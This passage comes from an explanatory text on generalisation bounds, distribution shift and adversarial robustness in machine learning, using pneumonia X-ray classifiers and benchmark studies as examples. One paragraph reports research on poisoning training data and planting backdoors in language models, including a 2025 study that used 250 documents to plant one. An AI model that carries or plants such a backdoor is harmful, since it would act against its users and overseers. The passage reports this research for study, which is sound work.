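| 2 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 729 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 3.72 | 3.82 |

Even the best choice, three bins, allows a gap of 0.43. Deep networks do worse, because each layer can magnify a small difference in the input. If a ten-layer network's activation functions don't amplify differences, and the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 2, Xu and Mannor's formula gives an *ε* of about 1,000 times the cell width. An *ε* of 0.1 would then require about 10,000 bins per feature.

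The condition on losses need not hold for every training example. If it fails for 5% of them, perhaps because they lie close to the classifier's boundary, the bound rises by at most 0.05*M. Xu and Mannor call this relaxed property pseudo-robustness. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses it for neural networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model. The theory requires a bounded input space, and pseudo-robustness allows a few inputs to fall outside it.

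### Is robustness necessary for generalisation?

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Generalising here means that the expected loss does not stay above the training loss as the training set grows. Weak robustness, which does not use cells, requires that on nearly all fresh test sets of the same size as the training set, the average loss exceeds the training loss by an amount that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (Bellet and Habrard, 2012) proves a similar equivalence for algorithms that learn to measure the similarity of two examples.

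The theorem does not show that the original robustness property, defined with cells and *ε*, is necessary for generalisation. It concerns weak robustness, which is close to a restatement of generalisation because the average loss on a large i.i.d. test set is almost always close to the expected loss. Xu and Mannor's conclusion that robustness is a fundamental property for learning algorithms to work therefore goes further than the theorem supports.

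### Tighter bounds

For twelve years nobody managed to reduce the bound's dependence on √*K*. In the worst case it cannot be reduced, since for some distributions the cell frequencies really do stray that far. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, got around this by using the training data. Real data tend to crowd into a few cells, so they count only the *T* cells that contain at least one training example. For a loss of at most 1, their replacement for the second term is

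(√2 + 1) · √(*T* ln(2*K*/*δ*) / *n*) + 2*T* ln(2*K*/*δ*) / *n*.

If 100,000 examples occupy only 100 of a million cells, the new term is about 0.35, compared with 3.7 for the old one. But if there are 1,000 cells and the examples occupy all of them, the new term is larger, at about 1.0 compared with 0.118. The new bound helps only when most cells are empty, and computing it requires the training data.

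Kawaguchi and colleagues counted occupied cells in several standard image collections and found far fewer than *K*. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because *K* can be so large that any dataset would occupy only a tiny fraction of the cells. MNIST, one of the collections, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and cells 0.1 wide along every pixel make *K* about 10^784. The logarithm of 2*K*/*δ* is then about 1,800, and the new term falls below 1 only if all 60,000 images fit into at most three cells. The researchers also tried reducing each image to three numbers, which left 100 cells with fewer than 30 occupied. But images in the same cell may then look quite different, and the construction does not guarantee a small *ε*.

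*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) examines the other term, *ε*. Under the 0–1 loss, *ε* is either 0 or 1, and a single cell can make it 1 if the model is right about a training example in that cell and wrong about another input there. Than and colleagues argue that this happens even to the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier for a given distribution, if similar inputs can have different labels. They also claim that no choice of cells avoids this, which is too strong, because *ε* would be 0 if one cell held everything the Bayes classifier gets right and another held everything it gets wrong. Drawing those cells requires already knowing the Bayes classifier, though, so the objection still applies to cells that group similar inputs.

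They remedy this by replacing the worst cell with an average over cells, weighted by the share of training examples in each. They tested three versions on 20 public classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, using 10,000 cells. The earlier bound was above 1 for every model, and averaging over cells while keeping the worst case inside each cell made almost no difference. Averaging inside the cells as well gave bounds between 0.55 and 0.92. A third version, based only on the average loss in each occupied cell, gave bounds between 0.44 for the most accurate model, which had an error of 16%, and 0.63.

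These figures are below 1, but Than and colleagues estimated the losses inside the cells from 50,000 labelled validation images. The same images could be used to measure each model's error directly to within about 0.7 points. The bounds may help explain why a model generalises, since they show which regions contribute most to its error, but they are a poor way to measure how well it generalises.

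*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) presents a bound that needs no robustness assumption and is computable from the training data. It reports values below 1 for 30 ImageNet models. The theorem behind the bound cannot be right as stated. A counterexample is a model that memorises its training examples and is wrong about everything else. Its training loss is 0 and, if inputs vary continuously, its expected loss is 1. Yet with a suitable number of cells, the bound for this model shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

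### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability is another route to such guarantees. An algorithm is stable if removing or changing one training example has little effect on the model it produces. For the X-ray classifier, stability concerns how the model would have differed if one of the 39,000 training images had been missing. Robustness concerns the existing model's loss on a new image that shares a cell with a training image.

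An algorithm can be robust without being stable. Kawaguchi and colleagues give the example of the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The lasso is robust because the penalty keeps the weights small, so similar examples have similar losses. It is not stable because it tends to give many features a weight of exactly zero, and when two features carry nearly the same information, changing one training example can change which of them it keeps.

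Kawaguchi and colleagues find that each approach suits certain settings. For instance, in a regression with rare but very large outliers, their bound can be much tighter than one based on stability, because the stability-based bound depends on the largest possible label.

### When the cell probabilities change

Theorem 3 covers new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Xu and Mannor also prove a version that relaxes the independence assumption. It allows each example to depend on the one before, as in a robot's successive observations, as long as the process settles quickly into a single long-run distribution. The resulting bound is much looser: with the numbers used above, the second term is about 0.49 instead of 0.118, even in the most favourable case.

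A change of distribution is more serious. The algorithm that diagnoses pneumonia from the corner mark is (4, 0)-robust, and with four cells and 39,000 training images the second term is only 0.017. The theorem therefore guarantees that its error at the first hospital is close to its training error of about 10%. At the second hospital its error is 50%, although the algorithm, the cells and *ε* are the same.

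Xu and Mannor conjectured that a similar bound would hold for mismatched data, with an extra term for the difference between the two distributions. The following derivation of such a term is not theirs and does not come from any of the other papers cited here. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of cell *i* under the training distribution *p*₀, *qᵢ* its probability under the distribution in use, *p*\*, and *Lᵢ* the average loss in cell *i* under *p*\*. The expected loss in use is Σ *qᵢLᵢ*, which equals

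Σ *pᵢLᵢ* + Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)*Lᵢ*.

The earlier proof applies to the first sum, because the condition on losses holds for every point in a cell, whichever distribution the point comes from. The first sum is therefore within *ε* + *M*√((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/*δ*))/*n*) of the training loss. In the second sum, both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the cells that gain probability gain exactly what the others lose, which is ½ Σ |*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*|. Since each *Lᵢ* lies between 0 and *M*, the second sum cannot exceed *M* times that amount in either direction. The gap between the loss in use and the training loss is then at most

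*ε* + *M* · √((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*) + (*M*/2) · Σ |*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*|.

For the corner-mark model the extra term is as large as the damage:

| Cell | First hospital, *pᵢ* | Second hospital, *qᵢ* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, pneumonia | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Marked, healthy | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Unmarked, pneumonia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Unmarked, healthy | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.80, and half of that, 0.40, equals the rise in error. The second hospital could not compute this figure without labelling some of its images. From unlabelled images, it could learn only that the share with a mark had risen from 34% to 50%, a difference of 0.16.

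Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) published a similar bound in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*. Their extra term is *M* times the sum of the differences in cell frequency between the training set and a sample from the new distribution, without the factor of one half. They point out that a shift that only moves examples within their cells adds nothing to this term. Such a shift can still change the loss by up to *ε*, so the advantage depends on the loss barely changing within each cell.

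An earlier bound, from *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2014), divides up only the inputs and treats the labels separately. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that the bound uses a number *λ* between 0 and 1 to limit how far the probability of each label, given the input, may change. At 0 these probabilities stay the same, and at 1 they can change in any way. The share of marked images that show pneumonia falls from 79% at the first hospital to 30% at the second, so *λ* must be at least 0.62. The value of *λ* has to come from prior knowledge because it can't be worked out from unlabelled images.

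### The worst case within each cell

Algorithmic robustness is closer in form to adversarial robustness, although its name suggests protection against ordinary change. Its condition must hold for every possible example in a cell, including those too odd for any hospital to produce, and not just on average over the likely ones. Xu and Mannor took the idea from robust optimisation, which chooses the solution that does best under the worst disturbance in a given set. Earlier work by Xu and others had shown that two standard methods, the lasso and the support vector machine, in effect minimise their training loss under the worst small changes to the training data.

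Xu and Mannor make the connection exact in another result. Suppose that moving any training example by up to *γ*, in any direction, changes the loss by at most *ε*. Then the algorithm is (*K*, *ε*)-robust, where *K* is the number of balls of radius *γ*/2 needed to cover the space of examples. Researchers who study attacks on classifiers want a similar guarantee that no small change to an input, however cleverly chosen, does much harm. But they want it for the inputs a system receives in use, while Xu and Mannor's condition concerns only the training examples.

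The converse does not hold. A (*K*, *ε*)-robust algorithm may produce a model that is very easy to attack, because the definition does not limit how much the loss changes from one cell to the next. The corner-mark algorithm has an *ε* of zero, but adding a fake mark to a healthy patient's X-ray moves it into a cell where the loss is 1.

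## Distribution shift

A classifier's new data can differ from its training data in several ways, and the remedy depends on which of them has occurred. To tell them apart, researchers split the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors, in either order:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* ∣ *x*) = *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* ∣ *y*).

For chest X-rays, *P*(*x*) is the distribution of images, *P*(*y* ∣ *x*) is the probability of pneumonia given an image, *P*(*y*) is how common pneumonia is, and *P*(*x* ∣ *y*) is the distribution of images among patients with or without pneumonia.

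| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y* ∣ *x*) | More elderly patients arrive, but a given image still means what it did |
| Label | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x* ∣ *y*) | Pneumonia becomes rarer but looks the same |
| Concept | *P*(*y* ∣ *x*) | Sometimes *P*(*x*) | Radiologists begin to count fainter shadows as pneumonia |
| Subpopulation | The shares of known groups | The distribution within each group | Children go from a tenth of the patients to half |
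| Performative | Any part, in response to the model's outputs | Depends on the case | Doctors treat high-scoring patients early, so fewer of them fall ill |

These kinds of shift overlap. Label shift also changes *P*(*y* ∣ *x*), since a faint shadow is less likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. The kind of shift also depends on what counts as the input. When the hypothetical classifier moves to the second hospital, the corner mark becomes a much weaker sign of pneumonia. This is concept shift if the model's only input is the mark. If the input is the whole image and the lungs are enough to determine the diagnosis, *P*(*y* ∣ *x*) has not changed, and the same move is covariate shift.

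In subpopulation shift, the data come from a specified list of groups whose shares change between training and use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) describes the training distribution as a mixture Σ *wᵢPᵢ*, where *Pᵢ* is the distribution within group *i* and *wᵢ* is that group's share. Suppose 90% of the training patients are adults, for whom the X-ray classifier is right 96% of the time, and 10% are children, for whom it is right 76% of the time. Its average accuracy is 94%, but it would be 76% at a children's hospital. Researchers therefore usually judge a model under subpopulation shift by its accuracy on the worst group. If the groups encountered in use were absent from training, as with a new hospital, *WILDS* calls the problem domain generalisation.

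### A fall in prevalence

Label shift can ruin the usefulness of a classifier without lowering its accuracy. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm for 80% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of patients without it (its specificity). Under pure label shift both figures stay the same, because they depend only on *P*(*x* ∣ *y*). If the share of patients with pneumonia falls from 10% to 2%, the results for 1,000 patients are:

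| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, alarm | 80 | 16 |
| Sick, no alarm | 20 | 4 |
| Healthy, alarm | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy, no alarm | 810 | 882 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |

At the lower prevalence, six out of seven alarms are false. Staff might reasonably begin to ignore them, although accuracy has risen slightly.

If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities at the old prevalence, the hospital can correct them without retraining. It uses Bayes' theorem to multiply the odds of pneumonia by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90), or about 0.18. A score of 0.5 becomes about 0.16. The correction requires an estimate of the new prevalence, and it gives wrong answers if sick lungs also look different at the new hospital.

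### Shifts that a model causes

A model's own outputs can change the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of a prediction that a patient will develop heart disease. The prediction influences treatment and behaviour, which change the patient's chance of disease but not their age or smoking history.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a review, credits the formal treatment to Perdomo and colleagues. They replace the fixed distribution with a map *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution that results when someone deploys a model with parameters *θ*. The expected loss becomes

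*R*(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*f_θ*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*(*θ*),

so a change in *θ* alters both the predictions and the data that decide whether they are right.

Retraining may not fix a shift caused by the model's own predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% risk, doctors treat anyone above 20%, and treatment halves the risk. Only 15% of the group then fall ill, so the model seems to have overestimated. A new model trained on these records would give the group a 15% risk, doctors would stop treating them, and the risk would return to 30%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the formalism for such shifts also covers adversarial attacks, in which people change their inputs in response to a model.

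### Why a learner needs assumptions

No training method can protect a model against every possible shift. Suppose a model has to choose between two labels for each image from a new type of scanner, and its training data include no such images. Whatever labels it chooses, the training data are equally consistent with all of them being right and all of them being wrong. A learner can favor one possibility only by assuming something about how the new distribution relates to the old one.

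Plausible assumptions about distribution shift can still be too weak to guarantee that a classifier does well on new data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems by Ben-David and colleagues about learners that have labelled data from the old distribution and unlabelled data from the new one. Assuming covariate shift is not enough, even if the classifiers under consideration can barely tell the two sets of inputs apart. In one of the survey's examples, each input is a number and each classifier is a single cut-off. The training inputs might be 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all healthy, and the new inputs 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, all sick. No input changes its label, but a cut-off that is perfect on the training inputs wrongly classifies practically all the new ones as healthy. A guarantee also requires that some single classifier do well on both distributions, which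 nobody can check without labels from the new one.

Another theorem in the survey shows how much one such label can help. Suppose half of all possible images have the label "sick" and half "healthy", and a new hospital receives images from only one of these halves. If the learner knows this, a single labelled image from the hospital reveals the label of all the others. If the hospital supplies only unlabelled images, and the learner can't assume that similar images have similar labels, it can't tell which half they come from until one of them matches a labelled training image. With a trillion possible images, the theorem implies that the learner needs more than 770,000 training and hospital images in total to get the error below 10% with 90% probability.

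### Pneumonia models in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real counterpart to the invented classifier and its corner mark in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested them on held-out patients from those sources and on the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

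| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five falls were statistically significant. The two that weren't are both in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia.

The score of 0.931 is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the source hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals. It used, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

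The joint model's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was higher than both, so it probably did not get much worse at assessing lungs there, but it could no longer benefit from telling one hospital from another.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing 10,000 patients from each hospital and varying only how many had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The hospitals also differed in ways the experiment could not separate. For instance, the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, so part of the difference between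 hospitals may be concept shift.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Much smaller changes also lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the steps used to create the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. They drew images from the same sources, gave annotators the same instructions, and collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on the new images than on the original test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

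An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. But on ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 points,

and because the slope is greater than 1, better models lost slightly less. Their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder.

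Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old by how often annotators agreed that an image fitted its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) showed that noise in these agreement rates had biased the selection. When Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured the rates again and corrected the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from the unintended selection of harder images.

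### Effective robustness

Recht's line makes it possible to separate robustness from accuracy. A model with 80% on the old ImageNet test should get about 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71%, it has 2.4 points that its ordinary accuracy does not explain. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this surplus *effective robustness*:

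*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and *β* is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ achieve. They estimated *β* by fitting a line to 78 ordinary models, on axes stretched near 0% and 100%.

A technique can raise *ρ* while lowering accuracy on both test sets. Suppose it lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original test set and from 68.6% to 60% on the shifted one. Recht's line predicts 57.5% shifted accuracy for a model at 70%, so *ρ* rises from 0 to 2.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the technique's effect on shifted accuracy, which is −8.6 points here. They want both *ρ* and relative robustness to be positive.

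They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and distinguished natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from artificial ones such as added noise. Of the 204 models, 86 came from methods meant to increase robustness. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness under the natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. The best such model cut the accuracy drop on Recht's new ImageNet images from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another, trained on 300 million images, had a *ρ* slightly below zero.

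The results for adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to cause errors, depended on the shift. On Recht's images, resistance to attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness (−0.05). Two other tests used short stretches of video and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. The adversarially trained models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points on these tests, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 because their answers varied less from frame to frame but were wrong more often. The clearest benefit was on paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points of accuracy.

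### Shifts in real applications

ImageNet photographs are unlike the data in most uses of machine learning. *WILDS* collects ten datasets from actual applications, with data grouped by attributes such as hospital, camera, region or user. A model that detected tumours in tissue slides was right on 93.2% of new slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but on only 70.3% of slides from another hospital. A model for recognising toxic comments had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but 56.0% on the group where it was least accurate. Code completion accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.9% on unfamiliar projects.

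Koh and colleagues separated the effect of distribution shift from the difficulty of the new data. Wheat plants grow more densely in some regions, for example, which makes the heads of wheat harder to count regardless of a model's training data. So they also trained a model on a mixture that included data from the test regions. It scored 63.3% on those regions, compared with 49.6% for the model trained without such data. Difficulty cannot explain this difference, because both models were tested on the same regions.

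*WILDS* can't show how often distribution shift lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which it did. They also list several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including recognizing objects for driving in new locations and rating reviews by new Yelp users.

### A line between ordinary and shifted accuracy

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. On many pairs of datasets they found

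Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ *a* · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + *b*,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and *a* and *b* depend on the pair. The fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for Recht's ImageNet images and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Longer training, a larger model or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

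Where the line holds, a buyer can expect the model with the best ordinary accuracy to be the best after the shift too. But the tumour slides in *WILDS*, the case most like the pneumonia classifier, are an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, making the models with the best ordinary accuracy the worst after a shift.

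A model's results on one shifted test set may also fail to predict its results on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models with up to 30 billion parameters at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations between results on different shifted test sets were inconsistent across models and sizes.

### Training methods aimed at shift

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, treats all examples alike, whatever their source. Many researchers have tried to improve on it by telling the algorithm which group each example comes from. CORAL, one such method, penalises a network if the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each group. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group. Koh and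 colleagues compared all of them with ordinary training:

| Shifted test | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal photos, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The figures are accuracies, except for the animal photos, where the score weights every species equally. Of the ten datasets, only the toxic comment dataset showed a clear benefit, and it was the only one with pure subpopulation shift.

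Ordinary training has remained competitive with specialised methods on new domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists studies in which well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat those methods, including one from 2025 in which an improved version outperformed all recent rivals on DomainBed, a standard suite of tests. Small differences between methods may not hold up when experiments are repeated. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) cites earlier results in which CORAL, a specialised method, beat ordinary training by 47.6% to 46.1% on photos from new camera traps. In the paper's own runs of both methods, ordinary training won by 49.0% to 41.6%.

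The specialised methods do better when a known shortcut causes the failure. In the Waterbirds dataset, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, so a network learns to rely on the background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) finds the exceptions by disturbing the inputs of a trained network. The network's predictions flip far more often on these images because it has fitted each of them individually. Using them to rebalance the training data raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% possible with group labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead uses a few unlabelled images from the new distribution, and its method beats ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds. Several older methods did worse than ordinary training in the same comparison.

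*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. Removing a shortcut is feasible when it is simple and varies strongly between groups, like a background or a colour. It is much harder when the differences between groups are subtle and spread over many features, as they are between real hospitals. There is also less to gain from removing a shortcut when more data is available. In a test with coloured digits, an ordinarily trained model scored 13 points below a model without access to colour when each had 500 examples, and 3 points below with 2,000.

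Choosing among corrected models is also difficult because the groups that matter most often contain very few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that worst-group accuracy on validation data considerably overestimated the final result. If a minority group has only two validation images, a search over many settings can produce a model that classifies both correctly by luck.

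### Web-scale training and data coverage

Since 2021, image models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web have done far better on older tests of distribution shift. The best-known is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. It does well at recognizing objects in sketches and paintings, where models trained only on ImageNet's photographs did poorly. But the web also contains sketches and paintings, so these tests may not be a distribution shift for CLIP.

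*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters. The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, drawn or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of these labels, and used it to sort about 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the images, or 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar. The team then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million natural images and another on 57 million randomly chosen ones.

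| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million drawn | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on drawings when its training data contained none. The proportional loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. They did help a little, since a model trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation to new domains.

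Later evidence is more mixed. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues agree that web images already contain the blur and noise used in older tests, so they created six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people in a laboratory. Many models did poorly, but the best matched or beat the best human observers. Training on these exact distortions is very unlikely to explain that result. However, the test changes only how familiar objects look, not the relation between image and label. In controlled experiments with CLIP, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on a greater variety of domains improved accuracy on new ones. Yet adding pictures from a domain did not always help with kinds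 of object missing from those pictures.

Whether a model generalises or has already met similar conditions in training matters for predicting how it will perform in conditions that are rare on the web, such as on a hospital's private images. It makes no difference to a user whose conditions resemble something on the web. The two explanations are hard to tell apart for commercial models, because their training data are secret. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested statistical tools for detecting whether a benchmark was in a model's training data, and found that they gave false alarms under distribution shift or lacked statistical power on sets as small as a benchmark. *OODBench* (2026) infers from a fall in accuracy that its images are unfamiliar to closed models, but this inference is weak because images that are merely harder would also lower accuracy.

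### Language models and agents

For a language model, more than the input can shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution and notes that the task, prompt style or available tools may change after training. In a long conversation, the shift is partly performative because the model's earlier answers influence what the user writes next.

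A language model can solve problems unlike any complete problem in its training data if it can break them into familiar steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) analyses a model that writes out its reasoning and was trained only on single steps. The paper bounds the model's error on the full task by the sum of its errors on the steps, times a factor that depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. If each step has an error of 0.1%, the sum is 2% for 20 steps and 20% for 200. The bound therefore weakens as problems get longer, and it assumes that every step is of a familiar kind. The paper's experiments also showed that the model must keep explicit track of its intermediate results.

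Agents, which act through tools, face an added problem because one shift can lead to another. An image classifier's mistake on one X-ray does not alter the next X-ray, but an agent that misreads an unusually worded request might call the wrong tool and get back a kind of error that was absent from training. The agent then has to choose its next action based on that error. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) separates changes in users' requests, in the tools, in what the tools return, and in all three at once.

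A small experiment illustrates how large the effect may be. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model completed 66.7% of tasks in new ALFWorld environments but only 5.7% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Also training it to predict the results of its actions raised these figures to 76.3% and 10.8%. The model is very small by 2026 standards and was trained in a single environment, so the results may not apply to large commercial agents, whose training covers far more.

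## Adversarial robustness

A claim of adversarial robustness needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the pneumonia classifier, the attacker might be a patient who wants a sick note, has a copy of the model, and can alter each pixel by a barely visible amount. A defence that stops this patient may not stop one who can submit a completely different image.

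Attackers can change the inputs to a finished model, or poison the model by tampering with the data it learns from. Someone at the first hospital could relabel pneumonia images as healthy to make the classifier worse, or plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until an input contains a particular trigger. Poisoning may take very little data. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not establish whether it would survive the further training that commercial models receive. Most of the defences below protect against changed inputs but not poisoned training data.

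### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the expected loss low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an attacker move each input first. They choose a set *S* of allowed changes and look for the parameters *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of ℓ(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *p*₀.

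The inner maximum is the loss at the worst point the attacker can reach from *x*, and the expectation averages this over ordinary inputs. For images, *S* often contains every change that moves no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, written "ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255". The formula covers an attacker who knows enough to find the worst point, so a model that does well on it also does well against attackers who know less. But the original images still come from *p*₀, so a good result does not show that the classifier would work at the second hospital.

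Such small changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier computes the log-odds of pneumonia (the natural logarithm of the odds) by adding up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 3.1. For a sick patient with log-odds of 2, this lowers the log-odds to −1.1 and the probability of pneumonia from 88% to 24%. If each pixel moved up or down by the same amount at random, the total would typically change by only 0.03.

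### Adversarial training

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so adversarial training approximates it. For each batch of training images, it searches within *S* for altered versions with a high loss, keeps their original labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them.

The method's effectiveness depends on how well the search finds points with high loss. Mądry and colleagues repeated their search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that other searches of the same general kind would not find points with much higher loss, though they could not rule out isolated ones. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of attacked images correctly in their own tests and 44% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a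 stronger standard attack.

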